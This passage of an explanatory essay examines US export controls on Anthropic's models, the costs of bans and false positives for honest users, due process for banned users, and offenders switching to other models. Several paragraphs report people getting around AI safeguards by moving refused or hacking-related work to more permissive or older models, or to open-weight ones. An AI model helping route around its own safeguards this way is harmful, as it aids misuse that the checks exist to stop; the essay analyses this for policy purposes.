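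The department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded the officials.

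No other measure here took effect so fast on so many people. A prosecutor who wants one user's prompts must show a judge probable cause, but the department cut off all users of two models without publishing its evidence. American law also exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Users could reasonably ask Anthropic to follow the same kind of process when it bans them.

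### Does slow prosecution justify stricter control of access?

Those who favour stricter control can cite most of the delays in cross-border enforcement as support. Stopping an offender from using a model requires no treaty, no extradition and no consent from E. It can also happen before there is a victim, while even a successful prosecution may recover none of the money.

There is some evidence that such controls work. Anthropic found that its filters had limited a researcher doing hazardous virus work to its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. It also found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models in the period its report covers. But Anthropic is judging its own safeguards and can't count misuse it didn't notice.

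Slow prosecution means that something else is needed, but whether restricting frontier models would help depends on the crime. A powerful new model could let hackers break into systems they couldn't break into before, and restricting access for a few months gives defenders time to fix flaws first. Fraudsters can use older models, which can already clone a finance director's voice and write a script, so restricting the newest ones would hardly have protected the firm in A.

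Lawful users also pay for every restriction. Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of them criminals. Its software catches 90 of the criminals and wrongly flags only one in every thousand honest users:

| Users | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 100 | 90 |
| Honest users | 999,900 | About 1,000 |

With these invented numbers, about 92 per cent of the people flagged are innocent, even though the software correctly clears 99.9 per cent of honest users. The same problem arises whenever offenders are rare. Human review would clear many of the innocent people, but reviewers make mistakes too, as in the Canadian case.

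Companies should match their response to how certain they are of misuse. Honest users can usually pass an identity check in minutes, but they could lose years of work if they are permanently banned. Companies could therefore respond to weak evidence with a check or a temporary limit, and ban users only after a person has reviewed the case.

Due process is a harder problem. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, notes that Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks but has published no threshold for doing so. Users who fear a report may stop mentioning violent thoughts to a chatbot, including some it could have steered towards help. But no court could review every ban in advance, and a company that waited for one would leave fraudsters active. Companies could still publish their criteria, tell banned users the reason unless that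 would endanger someone, and have a different employee hear the appeal. In the EU, Anthropic already has to report on how it handles complaints about some features of Claude.

Users blocked by one model can switch to another. The platform for life-science researchers began using more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse. Researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Offenders can also download an open-weight model, which no company can switch off. OpenAI says China's covert online operations emphasise open-weight models that they run themselves.

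Controls can still help when offenders move to other models. An offender who has to use a weaker model may fail more often, and renting or buying the computers to run a large one costs money and leaves records. Companies can also warn one another, as Anthropic did when it told other AI companies how the dating-app studio was using their models. But the best open-weight models are only some months behind the strongest closed ones, and once offenders can download an equally good model, restrictions on a new model's hacking ability mainly burden people who obey them. Those restrictions should therefore have an end date or a regular review.
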